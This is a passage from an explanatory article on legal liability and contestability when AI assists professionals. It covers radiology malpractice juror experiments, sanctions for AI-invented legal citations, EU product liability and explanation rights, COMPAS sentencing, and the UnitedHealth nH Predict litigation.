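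*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 people, used a case in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed. Some participants read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, with the AI's result. Others read that she first interpreted it without AI, then looked again with the result.

| The missed brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
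|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found it | Nearly 75% |
| **Follow-up** | |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| AI found it, radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the result | 52.9% |

In the first experiment, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by nearly 20 percentage points when the AI had correctly flagged the scan, although the radiologist had made the same mistake on the same scan. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suggests that people assume AI gets everything right. Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. In the follow-up, they were also more sympathetic when they saw evidence that she had formed her own opinion before consulting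 the AI, even though she reached the same wrong answer.

In real trials, unlike in these experiments, jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with one another. Most claims settle before they reach a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect those cases too.

### Following the AI for protection

These results give doctors a legal reason to follow AI systems against their own judgement. How strong the reason is depends on how sure the doctor feels. Suppose she disagrees with the AI and thinks there is a probability p that she is right. If she follows the AI, the chance of a mistake is p, and if she keeps her own reading it is 1 − p. Let F be the chance that she loses a lawsuit after wrongly following the AI, and R the chance that she loses after wrongly rejecting it. Following carries less legal risk when p × F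 is less than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to:

p < R / (R + F)

The mock jurors' verdicts suggest that R is about 75% and F about 50%, which puts the limit at 60%. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would abandon her own reading whenever she was less than 60% sure of it, while one who wanted only to be right would do so below 50%. The penalty would therefore change a doctor's decision only when she was between 50% and 60% sure. If she recorded her own reading first, R would fall to about 53% and the limit to 51%, so the distortion would almost disappear.

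This calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally harmful and equally likely to lead to a lawsuit, which is often untrue of flags. A radiologist who accepts a false flag may only send the patient for another scan, which few people sue over, while one who rejects a correct flag may leave a patient to die. In such cases the 60% figure greatly understates the legal pressure to accept flags, and that pressure is likely to lead to more tests and more treatment for healthy people. Some of this caution also helps patients, since a missed bleed is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

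Doctors worry about lawsuits, but it is unknown how far this changes their diagnoses. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the software. In a British hospital study, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists had the same concern before the software arrived. After using it, they became comfortable overriding it, partly because they had access to the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked.

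Sara Gerke, the law professor who questioned Utah's acne pilot, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now doctors are safest using AI to confirm their own judgement. She expects that as AI becomes more accurate and more common, jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice, even when it departs from standard care.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers face a much simpler rule. An American lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made reasonable checks, so she is responsible for a fake citation whatever tool produced it. In June 2023, the judge in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* imposed a $5,000 penalty after two lawyers filed precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He found that they had deliberately avoided finding out the truth and then misled the court.

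Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

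Some of these decisions punished no one. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, examined the database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. When courts ordered lawyers to pay money, the median amount was $3,000. The largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case where lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them.

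Courts punish lawyers for being dishonest about an AI error as well as for the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations and evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief but fined only two of them (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. He had still broken the rules because he was answerable for the brief, but the judge took into account how little chance he had had to correct it.

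The number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though the latest figures may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Charlotin credits the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. The mistakes may also be changing form. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the court in *Fletcher* observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. These take longer to find than a case that doesn't exist.

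### Judges who issued AI-drafted orders

Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after litigants pointed out errors. An intern working for Neals had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors including misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

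Reuters (2025) reported that both judges told the committee's chairman the drafts had not gone through their usual review, and that both have since changed how they check rulings. Neals called the release of his draft "human error". That is a fair description of a missed check, and the judges, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, controlled the process that failed.

The judges faced lighter consequences than many lawyers have. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, so a litigant who lost because of an invented quotation could seek a correction or appeal but not compensation from the judge. The judges had to publicly explain their orders only because the litigants noticed the errors and a senator asked about them.

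### When a signature is enough

Holding the person who signed a court filing responsible works well for citations because she can check them with little effort before submitting it, and the court can check them the same way afterwards. The rule gives her a reason to make that useful check. The chatbot's opacity doesn't matter here, because nobody needs to know why it invented a case.

The rule becomes weaker as checking becomes harder. Hicks sorts mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A search of a legal database shows whether a cited case exists. Someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument, and consult a separate service to learn whether a later court has overturned it. A weak argument is the hardest to catch, because only a lawyer who knows the client and the case at hand can recognise it. In tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded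 points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

A client may never learn that a lawyer signed a document without contributing any judgement of her own. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* explains that a court can look up a case, but proving that a lawyer did this is much harder.

Predictions are harder still to check. A judge who signs a bail order can confirm that the defendant's age and record are correct, but she cannot confirm that a risk score of 5 is right for this defendant, however careful she is. If the court holds her responsible for the outcome anyway, she has an incentive to choose whichever option is easier to defend. It would make more sense to hold her responsible for what she controls, such as whether she checked the facts, considered what the score left out and gave her own reasons. Others should answer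 for the score itself, including whether anyone tested it on local defendants. The same applies to a reviewer who has too little time or information to catch a system's errors.

### Dividing duties between developer, hospital and clinician

Agyei's proposal for medicine assigns duties across the life of an AI system, from design and purchase to testing, use, monitoring and correction. It also covers who investigates when something goes wrong, who tells the patient and how the patient can obtain redress. She uses "accountability vacuum" to mean that there is a lack of clear duties that people carry out in practice, not that there is no law. Medsker and Virmani use the same phrase for a more sweeping failure, in which systems act faster than anyone can intervene and existing law doesn't fit what the systems do. Agyei's version describes an ordinary hospital better, since malpractice law already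 applies there. Her framework is a recommendation, and the law does not yet impose all of its duties.

Applied to the false alert, a division of this kind might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The training scans included too few skin folds | Developer |
| Nobody tested the software on local patients | Hospital |
| The alert threshold was too low | Whoever set it |
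| Staff had reported similar false alarms, but nothing changed | Hospital, and the developer if it knew |
| The radiologist had time to look at the scan but didn't | Radiologist |
| The radiologist had no time to look | Hospital |

Several rows could apply at once, in which case more than one party should answer for the injury. If a hospital investigated only whether the radiologist had looked properly, it might discipline her and leave the software producing the same alarms.

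One of Agyei's examples shows why some duties can't rest with the clinician. A widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developer chose cost as the target, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen the effect, which someone could discover only by comparing scores and illness across many patients.

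### Claims against the supplier

Suppliers often use contracts to pass risk to their customers. A typical software contract includes a warning that outputs may be wrong, requires the customer to check them before acting, and caps what the supplier has to pay, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a hospital that pays $200,000 a year for its software and loses a $2 million claim would have to pay at least $1.8 million itself, unless insurance covers it. The hospital may accept these terms because it has little bargaining power, even though it can't inspect the system as the supplier can.

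An injured patient has not signed the contract, so he can try to sue the supplier directly. This is difficult when the software is opaque, because he has to show what was wrong with it and that the fault caused his injury. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, identifies this as one of the main legal problems with opaque systems, since it is unclear whether the doctor was careless to rely on the output or the developer failed to test the software properly.

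The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses part of this problem. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Manufacturers are liable for injuries from a defective product even if they were not careless, and they can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

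The patient still has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the directive helps him in two ways. First, if he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Second, the court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- The supplier fails to disclose the evidence.
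- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury.

Under the directive, the court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The same rule applies to the link between the defect and his injury. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

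One false alarm would probably not be enough for the patient with the needless drain to prove that the software was defective. Nobody is entitled to expect software that never makes mistakes, and the supplier might have advertised an error rate of 5%. He would have a better case if he could show that the software raised false alarms on, say, 40% of scans with skin folds and that the supplier had never warned anyone. He could ask the court to order the supplier to disclose its test results and complaints from other hospitals. If the supplier refused, the court would presume a defect. Neither he nor the court would have to explain what happened inside the network.

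The supplier might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which is generally a defence under the directive. That argument would be hard to make about skin folds, because an ordinary test could have revealed the problem. The defence would fit the unforeseeable errors Matthias describes much better, so the law still leaves some of his responsibility gap open.

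The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it doesn't help a client who loses a lawsuit because of a chatbot's bad advice, or an applicant wrongly rejected by a bank's software. It also doesn't govern claims that a hospital or bank used a sound product carelessly.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A rejected loan applicant who wants compensation therefore has to rely on national liability rules and existing laws, such as those against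 discrimination.

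## How can an AI-assisted judgement be contested?

An AI-assisted judgement is usually easier to contest by showing that it rested on a wrong fact, or that the institution broke its own procedure, than by showing that an opaque system miscalculated. The challenger may be the person affected, such as a defendant or a patient, or a professional who disagrees with a tool that her employer makes her use. Both kinds of challenger depend on records that institutions often don't keep.

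### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013, police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, the commercial tool with a secret formula, rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge received its scores in a report, mentioned them, and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

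Loomis argued that the court's use of the score in sentencing him violated his right to due process. He couldn't check whether the score was accurate, because the company kept the weights secret. The score also described groups of offenders, not him, and it took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, although the judge had considered his COMPAS risk score. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. But it ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group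 data, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as high risk too often.

Loomis could therefore have corrected his record if it listed a conviction that wasn't his, but he couldn't find out how much his age had counted toward his score. The warnings don't make up for this, because a judge who reads them learns that a score may be wrong, but not in which direction or for which defendant, so she can't adjust for the error. The finding that the sentence would have been the same without the score is also hard to challenge, because only the judge could know how much the score had influenced the decision.

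A claim about the past is easier to disprove than a prediction. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota. Facial recognition software had picked her out from billions of photographs scraped from the internet. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she had never been to North Dakota. A judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, after she had spent more than five months in jail.

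The police do not know exactly how the software arrived at her name, but her alibi was enough to show that it was wrong. Loomis could not use an alibi to challenge his risk score, because it was a prediction about what he might do in the future.

### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can contest the result, put their case and ask for a human to intervene. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But a company could try to avoid these duties by pointing out that someone else took the final step.

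The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling (2023) made it much harder for a company that produces scores to avoid explaining them by saying that someone else makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

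The court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. The German court that referred the dispute had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. A lender whose staff often approve people with poor scores could argue that the rule doesn't apply, and an applicant would need the lender's approval figures to challenge that argument.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court explained what meaningful information has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from the personal data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the customer could not understand them. The court suggested that it might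 be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A company that wants to protect its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. National law cannot make it a general rule that trade secrets take priority. A judge may therefore see material that the customer cannot. This procedure deals with secrecy but not complexity, since even an expert might be unable to explain a decision to the judge from a neural network's weights.

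Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person who suffers a serious adverse decision based on an AI system's output can demand that the organisation using the system clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including credit scoring and recruitment. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it applies even when a person made the final decision.

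Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86. However, the rules that determine which of these AI systems count as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, so a person who relies on Article 86 before then can expect a dispute about whether it covers her case.

### What a counterfactual lets someone challenge

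American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But according to the official commentary on the regulation, it may write "length of residence" without explaining how that counted against her.

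A counterfactual explanation is more useful, because it describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with a higher income, the loan would have been granted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The lender can find such a change by editing the application and rerunning the software, without understanding how the software works.

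Suppose a lender gives one point for every €1,000 of income and two for every year at the same address, subtracts ten for each missed payment, and approves anyone with 45 points. An applicant earns €38,000, has lived at her address for four years and has one missed payment on record. She gets 38 + 8 − 10 = 36 points, and the lender refuses the loan. At least three counterfactuals are true:

| Change | New score | What she could do about it |
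|---|---|---|
| Income of €47,000 | 45 | Correct the figure if it is wrong, or apply again when she earns more |
| No missed payment | 46 | Dispute the record if the payment wasn't hers |
| Nine years at the address | 46 | Argue that the rule disadvantages recent immigrants |

When a lender explains a refused loan by listing changes that would have led to approval, known as counterfactuals, it chooses which ones to report. If it mentions only the applicant's income, she may spend a year trying to earn more when the real problem is somebody else's missed payment on her file. A fair explanation would include several counterfactuals, beginning with those about facts she can check.

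She cannot learn from any of the three whether the lender should require 45 points, whether the points predict who will repay, or whether the lender approved other people with 36. To challenge the rule itself, she would need results for many applicants. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval, since the lender may have replaced the software by the time she earns €47,000.

A counterfactual can give people grounds to object even when it involves something they cannot change. If Loomis had learned that his risk would have been "medium" had he been ten years older, he could have argued that youth is a bad reason for a longer sentence.

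### One challenge to an insurer

The case of Gene Lokken shows how far a challenge can get when the institution denies that the software made the decision. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to US public insurance for older people. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

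His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, denied this in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The spokesperson said the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, while coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

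A patient whose insurer refuses care can appeal twice to an independent review organisation, then to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. Meanwhile, the patient has to pay for the care or go without. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not the program's error rate. If both figures are right, appeals corrected fewer than two refusals in every 1,000, and nobody outside the company examined the roughly 998 that were not appealed.

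The best argument at this stage focuses on the patient rather than the program. In February 2024 guidance, the federal agency that runs Medicare told these insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and not on an algorithm alone. A family can therefore ask which facts show that the patient no longer needs care, and have his own doctor respond to them.

The lawsuit would normally have ended because none of the plaintiffs had completed all four levels of appeal, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so that no case could reach a judge. The court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

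The court then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The other two concern the insurance contract, in which UnitedHealth had told customers that its clinical staff and physicians made decisions about their care. The main question in the case became whether people had made the decisions as promised, rather than whether nH Predict was accurate.

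**The documents.** That change determined what the plaintiffs could see. In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) divided their requests roughly like this:

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions | The program's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
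| Policies and training for these claims since 2017 | Documents on whether nH Predict meets general medical standards |
| Appraisal, pay and discipline records of the staff who recommend how much care to cover | Discipline records of all other staff |
| Savings it expected from buying naviHealth, the program's developer | The group's overall revenue and profits |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

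The court let UnitedHealth withhold the program's code because it wasn't relevant to a claim about the contract, not because it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs may therefore learn why the company bought the program and how it treated staff who departed from its projections, but not why the program projected a particular number of days for Gene Lokken. They may not need that explanation. If the records show that doctors had no real freedom to change the refusals they signed, the plaintiffs can argue that the signatures were a formality.

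More than four years after Lokken's injury, no court has decided whether the program determined anyone's care. UnitedHealth had until 29 April 2026 to produce the documents, some of them nearly nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In May, magistrate judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected customers, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. The plaintiffs want compensation for having overpaid for their insurance, according to their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026). A *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. It also told the parties to propose new dates, so the December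 2026 and December 2027 dates may both slip.

Similar cases against two other insurers are at about the same stage. Plaintiffs suing Humana say it also used nH Predict, and a judge allowed claims of fraud and breach of contract to proceed (Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025)). Humana says in the *Rule 26F Report* (2025) that physicians make every refusal individually. The Kentucky federal court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a January 2027 deadline for Humana's reply on whether the case can cover all affected customers. In one of the cases over Cigna's bulk refusals, the company has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A single patient could not read that much, which is one reason these challenges are brought as class actions.

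### Professionals who object

Staff who use a program like nH Predict may disagree with it too. Potter reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across a care coordinator's patients, she could still give one patient two extra days, but she would have to shorten other patients' stays to make up most of that time.

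Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law gives the clinician authority over the software, but clinicians who overrule it could still be penalised under a target like naviHealth's.

The Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023) describes Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Medical Center who received an alert that her cancer patient had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce blood counts like those of an infection. She could override it only with a doctor's approval, and she said she would face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, although this carried a risk of infection, and the alert proved false.

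Beebe was also a representative of the California Nurses Association, whose members can file an "assignment despite objection" form when they consider their workload unsafe. The nurse tells her supervisor, carries out the assignment under protest and sends a copy of the form to the union. Nurses could use a similar form for AI alerts, recording the output, the facts it seemed to miss, what they would have done and whom they told.

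One such form proves little, but many together can reveal a fault. Suppose 12% of a hospital's sepsis alerts are right overall, and nurses on the leukaemia ward collect 50 alerts of which only one is right. If the software worked as well there as elsewhere, a result that poor would occur only about 1% of the time. The nurses could reasonably ask the hospital to test the software on leukaemia patients, even though they couldn't explain how it works. They would need to record every alert, because false alerts alone wouldn't show how often the software is wrong.

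Employers can use the same records against staff. A log of overrides shows which alerts were wrong, but it also shows which nurse overrides most often, and a manager may treat her as a problem before anyone checks whether she was right. German law gives employees some protection. Works councils, which staff elect to represent them, have a say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance, and can call in an expert when an employer introduces AI. At a bank like the one whose loan officers could not overrule the software, a council could insist that written objections go to the team that tests the software, and that managers not use those objections in appraisals.

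### Reconstructing the decision

Every challenge eventually depends on what someone recorded at the time. A full reconstruction needs more than the system's answer:

| Record | What a challenger can check |
|---|---|
| The inputs, including any documents the system looked up | Whether the facts were correct and complete |
| The model version, prompt and settings | Whether later tests use the same system |
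| The output and the threshold applied to it | How close the case was to the opposite result |
| What the professional saw, and when | Whether she formed an opinion of her own first |
| Her reasons, written at the time | Whether she judged the case or only approved the output |

The organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks much of the information it needs to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) points out that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people controlled by different organisations. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds. If a lender refuses someone a loan in spring and she complains in autumn, the supplier may have replaced the model in between,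 and the lender may be unable to establish which version it used.

The police in Lipps's case depended on a chain of this kind. They attributed part of the error to a "partner agency" that had used the AI tools. The software's manufacturer said that trained officers must corroborate a match independently. Vagle finds it unclear how much anyone did so before the warrant. A written record of what officers had done to confirm the match would have let Lipps's lawyer see at once that nobody had checked where she was.

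Running the system again can't replace such a record, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently, sometimes even when it is set to always pick the most likely word. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model one prompt 1,000 times on this setting and got 80 different answers. A server handles many users' requests together, and how many it handles at once can change the order in which it adds numbers. Each order rounds slightly differently, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. The researchers removed the variation by rewriting the software to keep the order fixed, but a customer of an ordinary AI service can't do that.

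Failure to reproduce an AI system's answer can support a challenge to it. If an expert reruns a refused loan application 20 times with the original version and settings, the system might approve it 12 times and refuse it 8 times. The original refusal would then have depended largely on chance, and the lender would struggle to defend it. If the system refuses the application all 20 times, the refusal is reproducible but may still be wrong.

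Nobody can rerun a professional's judgement to see how it was reached. A loan officer who explains a refusal a year later may sincerely give reasons she worked out afterwards, so a short note from the day of the decision is better evidence than a long statement written for a court. Such records also have to be kept until someone asks for them. When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, organisations will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Lokken's estate sued more than a year after his cover ended, so under a six-month minimum the insurer could have lawfully deleted its logs before the case began.
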